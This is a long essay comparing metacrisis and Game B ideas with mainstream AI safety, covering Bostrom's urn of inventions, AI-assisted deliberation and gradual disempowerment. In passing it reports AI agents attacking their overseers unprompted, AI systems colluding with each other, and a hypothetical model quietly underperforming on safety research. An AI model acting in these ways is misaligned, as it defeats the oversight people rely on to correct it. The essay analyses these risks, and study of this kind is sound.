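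Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Neither secrecy nor a ban on the materials works, because other scientists rediscover the method and the materials are everywhere. Bostrom considers it luck that real bombs instead need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

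His hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when national security is at stake.
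- People and states have many different motives, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a drop of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. Protecting against black balls in general would require much stronger preventive policing and global governance. Some inventions would require real-time surveillance of the whole world, possibly in place before anyone made them. Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false. He also suggests narrower measures that would protect against some black balls. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own DNA synthesis machines.

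Alexander's solution is more centralised still. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes his conclusion that the only way to protect human values from competition is to "install a Gardener over the entire universe". Alexander warns in the same essay that perfect coordination from above risks a Stalin, but Carlsmith thinks Alexander ends up accepting a good deal of that risk. Carlsmith also points out that a plan to take control of everything for good ends looks much like the AI takeover it is meant to prevent, with the main difference being the values of whoever wins.

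Schmachtenberger rejects even a benevolent ruler. He told The Jim Rutt Show that a ruler has to reward the people one step below, who could otherwise arrange a coup, and that those people have to reward the people below them. Anyone willing to do something terrible to gain power forces the ruler to be just as ruthless. This is a good objection to a human dictator, but an AI Gardener might not need supporters. The danger is that nobody could remove it if its makers had got its values slightly wrong.

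Bostrom concentrates on policing and governance, while Schmachtenberger also wants to change people's motives. Changing motives could help a great deal with races between companies or states, where most participants would prefer to slow down, but it would help much less against a weapon that anyone can make. If one person in a million wanted to destroy civilization, there would be about 8,200 such people in the world, and a cultural change that won over 99% of them would still leave 82.

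The third attractor also needs some way of watching people. Schmachtenberger's model is the village, where everyone sees what everyone else is doing. Neighbours would notice when someone was becoming dangerous and would look after that person. He expects Chinese-style state surveillance to fail eventually because tight control stifles innovation.

Villagers can watch one another more closely than a police force can, but they may not want to stop a member who plans to do harm. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo was a close community where many members lived and worked together, and it made the nerve gas sarin and released it on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Surveillance by neighbours can also become oppressive, because villages can be harsh towards people who are merely different.

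### The design criteria

Schmachtenberger and his colleagues have not published a constitution or an economic plan for the third attractor. They offer conditions that any lasting civilization would have to meet, which Civilization Emerging calls "design constraints". Across their writings and interviews, the main ones are:

- **Incentives:** Prices and rewards count externalities, so that nobody gets ahead by passing costs on to others.
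- **Materials:** They circulate in closed loops, and the economy does not have to keep growing. In Denizen's *Game B with Jim Rutt and Jordan Hall*, Rutt estimates that Americans would have to take about 80% less from nature and Europeans about 60% less.
- **Cooperation:** One person's gain does not reduce anyone else's, and ideally adds to it.
- **Decisions:** Communities small enough for people to know one another make most of them, and common rules link the communities.
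- **Education:** Schools and families raise adults who can be trusted with powerful technology.
- **Burden of proof:** If a technology might do irreversible harm, its developers have to show that it is safe before they release it.

Schmachtenberger's example of non-rivalrous cooperation is the supermarket trolley. A shop keeps enough trolleys for its busiest hour, so one customer taking a trolley doesn't leave the next without one. He wants to treat cars and many other things the same way, and says he knows of no model that would work while private property remains. People who no longer had to buy these things could spend their time on art or inventions, which everyone would enjoy.

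Schmachtenberger suggests that a shared fleet could meet peak demand with about a twentieth of today's vehicles. That looks too low. Cars are parked about 95% of the time, so a twentieth of them would cover average demand, but not rush hour unless people also shared rides. Sharing wouldn't end rivalry either. Schmachtenberger argues that creative people have no reason to compete, because artists such as Dalí and Escher can't be ranked against each other. But they do compete for audiences, since nobody has time to look at everything.

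The burden of proof is the most practical of these criteria for AI. Schmachtenberger and Hagens contrast it with the history of leaded petrol, which governments banned only after it had done enormous harm. It is hard to decide how much proof is enough. Schmachtenberger has said that checking a technology for every long-term side effect takes vastly more work than inventing it. Rutt replied that this seemed to mean never doing anything. If developers had to rule out all harm, they could not release even simple products, such as an improved bicycle.

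Drug regulation shows that a more limited version of the rule can work. American companies have to show that a new drug is safe and effective before they can sell it, but they don't have to foresee every consequence for society. Schmachtenberger himself complains that the required trials can cost a billion dollars, and that companies therefore study only treatments they can patent and neglect substances that occur naturally in the body. Public money for trials could fix much of that problem without abolishing the rule.

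Someone also has to enforce these criteria. A community that required proof of safety could not protect itself from a neighbour that didn't. If each community had 150 people, the world would have about 55 million communities. Any of them could overfish the sea or release a dangerous technology at the expense of the others, so the multipolar trap would reappear between them.

Rutt proposes designing the links between communities first. He wants protocols, or common rules for how messages, goods and people move between communities, with the internet as his model. But a computer has to follow the internet's rules to connect, while a community can gain by breaking a shared rule, for example by catching more fish than a limit allows. The communities would still need a way to punish cheats, which would again require some form of Bostrom's global governance.

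Rutt and Schmachtenberger also disagree about how much design is possible. Schmachtenberger thinks any transition needs an adequate blueprint first. Rutt spent years around complex-systems researchers and doubts that anyone can predict how a society will develop. He warns against thinking like an engineer or architect, and would rather try many arrangements and see which survive. That seems safer when mistakes are reversible, but it doesn't help with a technology whose first failure could kill everyone.

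### The rise and break-up of Game B

Game B began with a conversation between Rutt, a former technology executive, and Jordan Hall, a technology entrepreneur. They knew each other slightly from the Santa Fe Institute, an American centre for research on complex systems, where Hall was a trustee. After a trustees' meeting in about 2008, they talked for three or four hours and found they saw society's problems in much the same way.

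In 2012 Rutt put his ideas into a 64-page paper and sent it first to Hall. That September eight or nine people met in Staunton, Virginia, and decided to start a political party, although Rutt admits they knew nothing about how parties worked. They held about five meetings over nine months, and the core group grew to between 25 and 30 people.

The Emancipation Party launched in late 2012. Its platform included a "citizenship wage" (a form of universal basic income), a new monetary system, much greater openness in public life and an end to the war on drugs. Rutt still admires these ideas but says the party's membership scheme was too complicated. He also thinks the group was naive to expect ten reforms to put the world right.

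"Game B" first labelled a ramp on the group's whiteboard that led people towards the party. As the meetings went on, most members concluded that no party could change enough by passing laws. The ramp became the main project, which aimed to create "a new civilization-level social operating system", and the party faded away.

Then the group broke up. Some members wanted to focus on institutions, while others thought people had to change themselves first. They were also trying to raise money and to build their own discussion site from Reddit's code. The online community had at most about a hundred members, but its factions could no longer work together. Rutt told everyone to go into "spore mode", like a fern whose spores can lie in the ground for years before they grow. He told Denizen that they had never discussed governance and had assumed it would somehow emerge.

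This failure is awkward for part of the theory. Hall argues that cooperation arises spontaneously in groups of up to about 150 people (Dunbar's number, after the anthropologist Robin Dunbar) because everyone deals with everyone else so often. The Game B group was smaller than that and fell apart. Its members lived far apart and did much of their work online, though, so it was not the kind of village Hall has in mind. But Ostrom's successful fishers also had rules, monitors and ways of settling disputes, and did not rely on small numbers alone.

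The number is uncertain. In 2021 the Swedish researcher Patrik Lindenfors and two colleagues repeated the kind of calculation behind it, which estimates human group size from the brains of other primates. Depending on the method, plausible group sizes ranged from 2 to 520 people.

### What Game B built

After the break-up, Hall worked on the theory with Schmachtenberger and the philosopher Forrest Landry. The name began to spread online in about 2018, and people who searched for it found a Facebook group that Rutt had set up in 2014 for the original members. The group, which had been getting about one post a month, grew to several thousand members, with about twenty subgroups on subjects such as parenting and education. Hall said he had almost no connection with this wider movement and feared that popularity had turned the idea into "pop music".

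Rutt's next plan was a network of settlements called Proto-Bs. Each would have 150 to 1,500 people and try its own rules. For example, one might share all income equally and another might share none. Members could move between settlements and take what they had learned with them. The settlements would trade, perhaps in their own currency, and copy whatever worked. Rutt says this network would distinguish them from ecovillages, which tend to remain isolated.

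This is a sensible experiment, but it was still a plan when the founders spoke to Denizen. They described no operating settlement, common currency or trade between communities. Game B had produced a party platform, a body of theory, online groups, a wiki that volunteers wrote without the founders, and many hours of podcasts. Clearer Thinking also credits Rutt as executive producer of a film, *An Initiation to Game~B*. These have brought people together and spread the ideas, but they can't show whether a Game B society would work.

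Rutt has since died of brain cancer. According to Life Itself's *In Memoriam Jim Rutt*, he was working on a book about Game B until his death. The wider search continues, though more visions have been proposed than tried. What Is Emerging's *Co-Creating the Third Attractor* (2025) names Game B as one of many similar visions, including "Metamodern Society" and "Regenerative Civilization".

### Living beside competitors

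A cooperative society has to survive among neighbours who may exploit it. If Game B refuses to fight, a stronger neighbour may replace it, like the people in Schmachtenberger's story who would not plough. If it arms itself, it is playing the old game. His answer on The Jim Rutt Show, which he offers as a thought experiment, has five steps:

1. In the new society nobody can get ahead at the expense of the whole, so nobody has a reason to lie or hide information.
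2. People who can trust what they hear coordinate better and invent more.
3. Life there becomes visibly better. Enthusiasts join first, and others follow when they see the results.
4. The society supplies outsiders with solutions they need, so they have a reason not to attack it.
5. It publishes its methods freely, and anyone who adopts them becomes more cooperative too, so nobody can turn them into a weapon.

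Hall thinks a small Game B could overtake the existing order, which he and Rutt call Game A, by innovating faster. He gave an example on The Jim Rutt Show in 2019. Game A starts with a power of 1 million and gains 100,000 per period. Game B starts with 10,000 but grows by 10% per period. Game B pulls ahead in the 71st period, and by the 80th it is more than twice as powerful.

Game B catches up in this example only because of the assumption that Game A's percentage growth keeps falling. Both sides start out growing at 10%, since Game A's gain of 100,000 is 10% of a million. If Game A also kept growing by 10%, it would always be a hundred times as powerful as Game B. If it kept growing by 5%, Game B would need 99 periods to catch up.

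Hall adds that Game B has to develop wisdom faster than power, or it will only "blow us up faster". Doing so may slow its growth. If Game B grew by 6% per period instead of 10%, while Game A grew by 5%, catching up would take 486 periods. If outsiders also took a tenth of Game B's power each period, even a 10% growth rate would become a 1% decline. The case for Game B depends on how much faster it can grow than Game A and how much of its power outsiders can take, and nobody has measured either.

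The fifth step in Schmachtenberger's answer is the weakest. Armies also depend on trust and honest information, and a group whose members cooperate well can be better at attacking others. Rutt himself says that forager bands with better rituals outcompeted their rivals because they were more cohesive. Cooperative methods are harmless to outsiders only if the cooperation includes them, and a hostile state could use the methods only among its own people. For example, it could adopt open accounting in its research laboratories and keep its army.

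Game B also has to keep out people who only pretend to cooperate. Rutt wants each community to have a "membrane", a set of rules about who and what may enter. This would help cooperative people deal mostly with one another, as they must for care to spread in the evolutionary model of AI developers. But Hall warns that modern life rewards people for looking virtuous, and a community with a reputation for trust would attract skilled pretenders.

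Game B would also need resources to get started. P2P Foundation's *Jordan Hall on the Emergence of the Game B of Universal Cooperation* lists "parasitizing Game A to boot up Game B" among the topics of the 2019 interview. In practice, a settlement could sell goods to the outside world, provide basic health care itself and use ordinary hospitals for the rest. This is a reasonable way to begin, but Game B would depend on Game A's hospitals, courts and armies for a long time, and Game A's collapse would endanger it too.

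Older communal societies offer some evidence. Israel's kibbutzim, the first of which dates from 1910, shared income equally for generations. The economist Ran Abramitzky found in *The Mystery of the Kibbutz* (2018) that the most skilled members were more likely to leave, because they could earn more elsewhere. After a debt crisis in the 1980s, most kibbutzim gave up equal pay. Higher wages outside were enough to draw members away without force. Game B expects the reverse, that people will leave the existing system to join it, though its proponents could reply that its members would be better off staying.

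The Hutterites, a Christian group that holds property in common, have done better. A few hundred of them settled in colonies in the United States in the 1870s, and there are now about 50,000, mostly in Canada. Their colonies usually divide when they approach about 150 people, which suits Rutt's plan. But they have grown through large families, and very few outsiders join. They also depend on their neighbours' tolerance. During the First World War, the American army imprisoned Hutterites who refused to serve, two of whom died, and most of the colonies moved to Canada.

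Competition for members is much better than war, because people who move can be better off and nobody has to die. But the governments and companies they leave lose workers, taxes and customers, and may try to stop them. East Germany lost nearly 3 million people to the West before it built the Berlin Wall in 1961. West Germany had attracted them with a better life, as Game B hopes to do, but it also had American, British and French troops to protect it.

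Game B would therefore replace violent rivalry with a milder kind. That would be a great improvement, and it may be all that "anti-rivalrous" can mean between societies. But the rivalry would stay mild only if someone prevented the losers from using force, and Game B's proponents have not explained who would do that.

### Taiwan's digital deliberation

An existing society can test distributed decision-making, as Taiwan has done for more than a decade. In 2014 students occupied its parliament for over three weeks to protest a trade agreement with China. Afterwards a government minister asked g0v, a community of volunteer programmers, to help the public discuss new laws. The volunteers created vTaiwan, which combined online consultation with broadcast meetings between officials, companies and citizens.

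For the online part, they often used a program called Polis. Participants write short statements, and others vote to agree, disagree or pass. They can't reply to one another, which removes the usual opportunity for insults. The program groups people who vote alike and highlights statements that have support in every group.

This can produce a different result from an ordinary vote. Suppose one group has 600 people and another has 400. A statement that wins 95% of the larger group and 10% of the smaller has 61% support overall. A statement that wins 60% of each has 60% support. An ordinary vote would favour the first statement, but Polis would highlight the second because most people in each group support it.

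The best-known case concerned Uber, whose arrival had divided passengers and taxi drivers. In 2015 participants agreed on practical matters such as insurance, licences and tax, and the government drew on these points when it let licensed taxis take bookings through apps. The government still had to enforce the rules. Uber suspended its service in 2017 after the government sharply raised fines, and returned two months later in partnership with licensed car-hire firms.

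By 2018, according to MIT Technology Review, vTaiwan had dealt with 26 issues, and about 80% had led to some government action. That is an impressive share, though many of the issues concerned the digital economy, where opinions were less fixed than on Taiwan's relations with China. Participants volunteered, so they did not represent the population. The government could also ignore the results, which led Jason Hsu, a legislator who had helped create vTaiwan, to call it "a tiger without teeth". Officials used it much less in the following years.

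A later experiment dealt with the problem of self-selection. In 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers to recruit people for a discussion of online fraud, including advertisements with faked videos of celebrities. The organisers selected about 450 people to reflect the population. The participants met online in groups of about ten, and AI helped summarise what they said. They strongly supported making platforms verify their advertisers and bear some responsibility for victims' losses. That July, parliament passed an anti-fraud law that imposed similar duties. The assembly may have made the law easier to pass, but few voters oppose action against fraud, so the government might have acted anyway.

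Taiwan's experience is evidence against the view that existing institutions cannot adapt, because an ordinary democracy adopted new ways of finding agreement and sometimes acted on the results. But the participants all lived under one government that could enforce what they agreed, while rival states have no common government to enforce agreements between them.

### The "Habermas machine"

Human facilitators can handle only so many discussions, so researchers have tried giving part of the job to AI. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the main study in *Science* in October 2024. They named their system after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that people can reach agreement through free and equal discussion.

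The system works with small groups, usually about five people. Each participant privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several statements that the group might accept, and another model predicts how each person would rank them. The system combines these predictions as if they were votes and shows the group the most promising statements. Participants rank them and write criticisms of the winner. The language model then revises the winning statement, and the participants choose again.

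The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the system's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points after the process. The revised statements gave weight to dissenting opinions. Results were similar in a virtual citizens' assembly of about 200 people who reflected the British population.

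These gains are useful but modest. The human mediators were ordinary participants who earned a bonus for doing well, so a professional might have beaten the system. Because participants never spoke to one another, the study does not show whether they came to trust or understand the people they disagreed with. The system also does not check facts, so a group can agree on a false statement. Finally, nobody had to give anything up, and people who agree to a sacrifice may still not make it, as when a fishing village agrees to catch less but keeps fishing as before.

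In a study published in 2025, Andrew Konya and colleagues used related methods outside the laboratory. They worked with about 138 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza, using language models and repeated rounds of voting to draft joint statements, including demands to world leaders. At least 84% of the participants on each side agreed with the statements. Such broad agreement is remarkable during a war, but the participants already worked for peace, and neither side's leaders had to accept the statements.

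In early 2025 the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky, invited residents to suggest and vote on ideas for its future through Polis, and Google's Jigsaw unit used AI to summarise the results. Nearly 8,000 people, about a tenth of the population, cast more than a million votes. They agreed widely on many local matters, such as health care and traffic. It is easier to agree that a city needs more doctors than to agree on who should pay for them, but the exercise showed that a city can consult far more people than would fit in a town hall.

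People may not want AI in this role, however. Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,850 Germans for a study published in 2025. Respondents were less willing to join a discussion run by AI and expected it to be of lower quality. Those who already saw AI as useful were less put off. If distrustful people stay away, AI may find common ground among the rest and present it as everyone's view.

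## How does the diagnosis differ from that of mainstream AI safety?

Technical AI safety researchers look for ways to make AI systems do what people intend, and governance researchers study the laws, treaties and company rules that could stop anyone from building or misusing a dangerous system. Most people who work on AI safety don't try to redesign civilization. Wilberg's essay *Metacrisis as a framework for AI governance* compares governance research with Schmachtenberger's theory and finds much common ground.

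### Where the two views agree

Metacrisis thinkers and mainstream AI safety researchers both treat AI as an especially serious danger because people can use it for almost anything, it can help to improve itself, and it spreads easily. Both groups expect global dangers to make one another worse, and blame races between companies and between states. When Wilberg presented the comparison in September 2025, he marked all of these points as "already well-known" in AI governance, which he found unsurprising given Bostrom and Alexander's great influence there.

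Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) has a chapter on "risk factors", which raise the chance of an existential catastrophe without being one themselves. For example, a war between great powers might leave most people alive but push governments to build worse weapons and stop cooperating over AI. To measure a risk factor, Ord asks how much lower the total risk would be without it. He estimates that roughly a tenth of this century's existential risk would disappear if the great powers had no prospect of fighting one another.

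This is a more exact way to ask whether rivalry is a common cause or only a contributing one. Rivalry includes much more than war between great powers, so its share could be far larger than a tenth. But Schmachtenberger's policy conclusion requires rivalry to account for most of the total, and he has not offered an estimate.

Dan Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024) covers the game theory of races, evolutionary competition and complex systems, so students of AI safety can learn much of the theory of multipolar traps without encountering the term "metacrisis". Wilberg thinks researchers have done less to study AI as part of a larger system of risks. They could, for example, study how much AI worsens conflict between great powers and how much that conflict makes AI more dangerous.

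### Where they differ

Schmachtenberger regards the AI race as one product of a civilization that has long worked against human values. The evidence Wilberg reports includes wars over resources, the decline in health after people adopted farming, and ancient societies that ruined their land. Such a civilization is hard to change because it rewards people for believing in it. AI governance researchers more often see a civilization that has made life better on balance but handles some dangers badly. They tend to favour specific rules for AI, whereas the metacrisis view suggests much greater intervention in markets.

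This disagreement rests on the dispute about progress, and it matters less for AI policy than it first appears. A society can be getting healthier and richer and still have no safe way to manage a technology that could kill everyone. People who think modern life is a triumph could support the same limit on AI development as people who think it is a disaster, though they would disagree about what else to change.

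Wilberg also asks what AI should be aligned to. A system that perfectly obeys one person could serve a tyrant, and one that follows current norms would preserve whatever is wrong with them. He wants AI and institutions to serve people's "real values" and the living world, an approach some researchers call "full-stack alignment". But someone would have to decide which values are real, and people who disagree would each want to make that decision.

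The other difference concerns authoritarian control, one of the two outcomes that the third attractor is supposed to avoid. Wilberg thinks AI governance concentrates on preventing uncoordinated disaster and should give equal attention to preventing tyranny. The two aims can conflict. If a single agency had to approve every powerful model, companies would have less reason to race, but whoever controlled the agency would gain enormous power. This is still a difference of emphasis, since, as Wilberg notes, researchers at the research organisation Forethought have studied how a small group could use AI to stage a coup.

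### Failures that nobody plans

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells several stories in which humanity dies out without any single person or AI system causing it. In one, a company hands management decisions to AI because it decides faster than people do, and its rivals do the same. Automated mines, factories and power companies then trade mainly with one another, until this "production web" needs nothing from anyone outside it. It keeps growing and eventually uses up what people need to live.

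Critch calls the competition behind this story a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning that it continues no matter which agents carry out its parts. If one company withdrew from the web, another would take its place. Critch regards wars and economies as the obvious examples. According to Collins's *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, a 2023 taxonomy by Critch and Stuart Russell covers related dangers under "diffusion of responsibility".

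Other safety researchers asked why a company with well-aligned AI would act against its shareholders' interests. It could automate everything, produce as efficiently as its rivals and still spend the profits as its owners wished. This is a good objection if the harm falls only on the owners. But if each company uses up a little of the air or water that everyone needs, its shareholders bear only a small part of the damage it does. Like Alexander's fish farmers, the shareholders could all lose a resource they share, even if each company's AI served its owners faithfully. The story therefore depends on governments failing to regulate the companies.

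*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) classifies the failures of groups of AI systems as miscoordination, conflict or collusion. Systems can miscoordinate even when their goals are compatible. One case study in the report covers AI drivers that fail to coordinate with others they have not met before, and another covers AI agents that attacked their overseers without being told to. The report lists seven risk factors, including selection pressures, unequal information and a lack of trust.

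Cooperation between AI systems can be harmful, whereas the metacrisis view usually treats rivalry as the problem and cooperation as the cure. If two shops' pricing systems collude, customers pay more. If one AI system checks another's work, people need the two to remain independent. A safe society would have to encourage some kinds of cooperation between machines and prevent others.

### How people could lose influence gradually

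*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) comes closest to Schmachtenberger's diagnosis. It applies the word "alignment" to societies as well as machines, and argues that people could permanently lose control of their future even if no AI system ever tried to take control.

Voting, strikes and boycotts help keep economies and governments roughly in line with what people want. Kulveit and colleagues think a subtler influence matters more, which is that economies and states cannot run without people. Workers' pay makes up about 60% of American output, and consumer spending about 70%. Workers spend their pay on what they want, so companies have a reason to make it. If AI did most of the work, less money would reach workers and their wishes would count for less.

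The same could happen to governments. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from people's work. If half the workers went on strike, it would lose 40% of its revenue. If AI companies instead supplied 90% and workers only 10%, the same strike would cost it 5%. Some states funded by oil already depend less on their citizens and listen to them less. A ruler also needs soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd, but a ruler with automated weapons would not need their consent.

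Culture has a similar safeguard. A movement that persuaded its members to stop working, eating or having children would not last long, because it would lose the people who spread it. If machines produced the goods and the messages, an idea could keep spreading after it had ruined its followers.

Competition makes these changes hard to refuse. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose to one that doesn't, and a government may fear falling behind a more automated rival. This is the same pattern as in Schmachtenberger's plough example, except that the people who adopt AI could also lose control.

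Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on the remaining human institutions to correct the others can merely move the problem. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Nobody would go hungry for lack of wages, but people would then rely on a government that no longer needed them. Wealthy AI companies could also fund political campaigns and advertising that encourage more automation, which would make them wealthier.

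The result might be comfortable, since in what the paper calls "relative disempowerment", people stay rich but have little say in what happens. In "absolute disempowerment", they can no longer afford the land, energy or food they need. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds the condition that people have no realistic way of ever regaining their influence. A country that uses AI to run its tax office, but can still replace both the software and the government, does not meet this condition.

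*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests how the process might begin. Teams of people and AI will probably compete with people working alone before fully autonomous AI does. If these teams win but their human members only approve what the AI produces, important work could drift away from human values even while people are nominally in charge.

All of this assumes that AI keeps improving while people lose influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, says they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption is open to doubt, because a society in which most people were losing their income and their vote might suffer revolts, financial crises or wars that stopped the process, possibly with terrible harm.

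### Would the owners of AI lose power too?

Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that the convincing versions of the scenario either depend on misaligned AI or leave a few people in control. If wages disappeared, the income would go to the owners of companies, land and computers, who could have AI invest it for them. Most people might become powerless, but it is harder to see why the owners would lose power.

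Davidson guesses that the disempowerment of everyone, despite aligned AI, is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He reasons that if researchers had solved alignment, each leader of the main governments and AI companies could ask a truthful and highly intelligent AI adviser whether the present course would cost them their power. These leaders number perhaps a few dozen, few enough to agree on a change. He would also give this risk lower priority because people could watch a gradual process unfold and respond later, when they understood it better.

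Defenders of the scenario reply that property is only as secure as the state that protects it. They also doubt that formal power guarantees real power. Britain collects taxes in the king's name, but the king does not decide how to spend them. A government's AI might likewise serve the institution instead of the person at the top, whose approval of decisions would become a formality.

The royal example also supports the other side, because English kings noticed that they were losing power. Charles I fought a civil war and was executed, and James II was deposed. If today's leaders resisted as hard, the process would not be gradual or quiet, though they might still lose.

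For most people, it matters little whether the last few dozen leaders keep their power. A world where a tiny elite no longer needs anyone else's work, taxes or loyalty is very close to the authoritarian outcome Schmachtenberger fears. Davidson's objection is therefore strong against the claim that all humans would lose control, but it does little to weaken the case for reforming institutions. It changes which reforms look urgent. Wider ownership of AI companies and limits on what leaders can order AI to do would address concentrated power, whereas keeping people in jobs that machines do better might achieve little.

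### Solving one problem without the other

Improving AI and improving institutions are separate tasks, and success at one would leave much of the other undone:

| | Researchers know how to align AI | Nobody knows how to align AI |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions stay as they are | AI serves its owners, who still compete, spy and pollute | Rivals hurry to build systems that they may not be able to control |
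| Institutions no longer reward racing | People can use AI for purposes they share | Developers can wait, but any powerful system they build may still act against them |

Schmachtenberger warns that if researchers solved alignment and nothing else changed, oil companies, dictators and armies would still use AI for their own ends. Better alignment might even speed up these uses, because people will hand more work to a system they can rely on.

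Suppose the great powers made peace and left all advanced AI to one careful international laboratory. With no rivals, the laboratory could take as long as it liked, which would be a great improvement. But as soon as it trained a system more capable than its own staff, it would still have to find out what the system's goals actually were.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explained in a 2025 interview for The Great Simplification why this is so hard. Developers use an automated process that adjusts an enormous number of numerical values inside an AI until it does well in training, rather than writing its goals as code, and nobody really knows how the result works. Soares compares this with evolution, which shaped people to pass on their genes but left them with other desires, so that they invented birth control. An AI trained to be helpful may likewise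 end up pursuing something that only coincided with helpfulness in training.

Less competition would not remove this difficulty. Suppose the laboratory's model quietly did worse work on safety research than on other tasks, and nobody could find the cause. Without rivals, the laboratory could stop training and keep looking, but it would still have to find the cause.

But extra time would help only if the researchers knew how to use it, and the fault could make that time less productive. If AI were responsible for 80% of the laboratory's safety research but completed a quarter less than it could have, the laboratory would lose 20% of its safety research output.

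Whether alignment or institutional reform deserves priority depends partly on how much each helps the other. Suppose that misaligned AI has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe and that bad institutions have an independent 20% chance. The chance of avoiding both is 56%. Solving alignment would raise it to 80%, and reforming institutions would raise it to 70%. But if reform also gave researchers enough time to halve the risk from misalignment, the chance would rise to 85%, and reform would be the better choice. Aligned AI might also help with reform, for example by checking whether countries were keeping to a treaty. This invented example leaves out how long reform would take, which is the question that divides the two camps most sharply.

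### Is there time to change a culture?

A dialogue posted on the Effective Altruism Forum dramatises this dispute. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good, and many AI safety researchers have come from it. In the dialogue, Amina runs an alignment project, and Diego, who works for her, has begun to doubt its value.

Diego points out that even if the first three developers of powerful AI use their method, the fourth might not. Amina replies that the aligned systems could stop the fourth. But Diego expects new dangers to keep appearing after AI, until people fail to stop one of them. He wants to change the culture that produces these dangers. He thinks people in that culture assume that humans are naturally rivals, that better technology is always good and that markets can solve everything.

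Diego and Amina then score this cause the way effective altruists often compare problems. They give it 10 out of 10 for scale, because it contributes to so many dangers, and 9 for neglectedness, because few people work on it. Diego suggests only 2 for tractability, meaning how much progress extra work would bring. Amina remains sceptical throughout.

The scores don't clearly rank one problem above the other. If they are multiplied, Diego's cause gets 180 and loses to a problem that scored 7, 6 and 6, which gets 252. Raising Diego's tractability score from 2 to 3 would reverse the order. If each point instead stands for a fixed multiple, the scores should be added, and Diego's cause wins by 21 to 19. The dialogue does not specify which method it uses, and it gives little evidence for the tractability score, which affects the result most.

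Amina mainly objects that there isn't time, just as a doctor treating a heart attack uses a defibrillator before recommending a low-fat diet. Diego replies that advanced AI may take longer than she expects, that culture can change quickly, and that technology, including AI, can speed up that change further. He also scales back his request, asking only that some effective altruists study the metacrisis and others bear it in mind.

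Forecasts from inside the industry strengthen Amina's case. Connor Leahy, founder of the alignment company Conjecture, told The Great Simplification in 2025 that the heads of the major AI companies expected AI to match people at any intellectual task within a couple of years. He found this plausible and thought superintelligence could follow within another year.

Soares was less willing to name a date. He told Hagens he was very uncertain about the timing, and his best guess was that large language models alone would not lead to superintelligence.

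Suppose a cultural programme starting now took 15 years to change how governments and companies behave. It would finish at the end of 2041, more than a decade too late if the company heads are right. A treaty that took three years to negotiate might also come too late, but by far less. If advanced AI instead took another 20 years, the cultural programme would finish five years before it arrived.

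AI has been improving fast enough to worry anyone planning a slow reform. METR measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In 2025 it found that this length had been doubling about every seven months for software tasks, which means it more than tripled each year. Few cultural movements have grown that fast, though the trend doesn't show when AI will match people at everything.

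Diego's point about uncertainty still holds despite these figures, because nobody can rule out a much longer wait and some people should prepare for one. The other replies are weaker. Slang and jokes can spread around the world in weeks, but Diego needs rival governments to start trusting one another. AI could help spread better values, but it could spread worse ones just as quickly and also speed up the technology that people are trying to control. One sympathetic reader, who had recommended these ideas to the rationalist community in 2021, agreed with Amina and regretted that the conversation had not started a decade or two earlier.

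There is therefore a reasonable case for giving a few researchers time to explore cultural change, but it is much weaker if this takes resources away from alignment research or efforts to secure an AI treaty.

### When the two sides talked

Hagens has put these questions to people who work on AI risk. In their interview for The Great Simplification, Leahy, who also advises the campaign group ControlAI, accepted much of Hagens's account. He said that the profit-seeking process Hagens calls the superorganism, not humanity, is building superintelligence, so he does not expect the result to be kind. He also doubted that social media and AI companies would be profitable if they had to pay for the harm they cause.

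But Leahy called it a "fake answer" for the heads of AI companies to say that they must race because others will. These are rich, well-connected people who could lobby governments or campaign publicly for a slowdown. In September 2026 the company heads did call for a slowdown, which partly supports his view because it shows that they were free to speak, though they still released stronger models.

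Under Leahy's plan, governments would first ban the steps that lead to superintelligence. He thinks a ban could delay superintelligence by at most about 20 years, because someone will eventually work out how to build advanced AI on a laptop. People would use those years to build better institutions and learn to make better moral decisions. Hagens had long believed that the economic system had to be addressed first, but he was also coming to think that AI had to come before it. Both men agreed that governance underlies all of these problems.

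This ordering is more practical than waiting for a new culture, but it still faces the coordination problem. Leahy said an agreement between the United States and China was necessary, so existing governments would have to achieve the hardest act of cooperation before anyone had reformed them. As evidence that they might listen, he said ControlAI had briefed more than 80 British members of parliament, after political consultants had predicted that nobody would meet the group. The briefings suggest that some politicians are easier to reach than cynics assume, but they are still far from a treaty.

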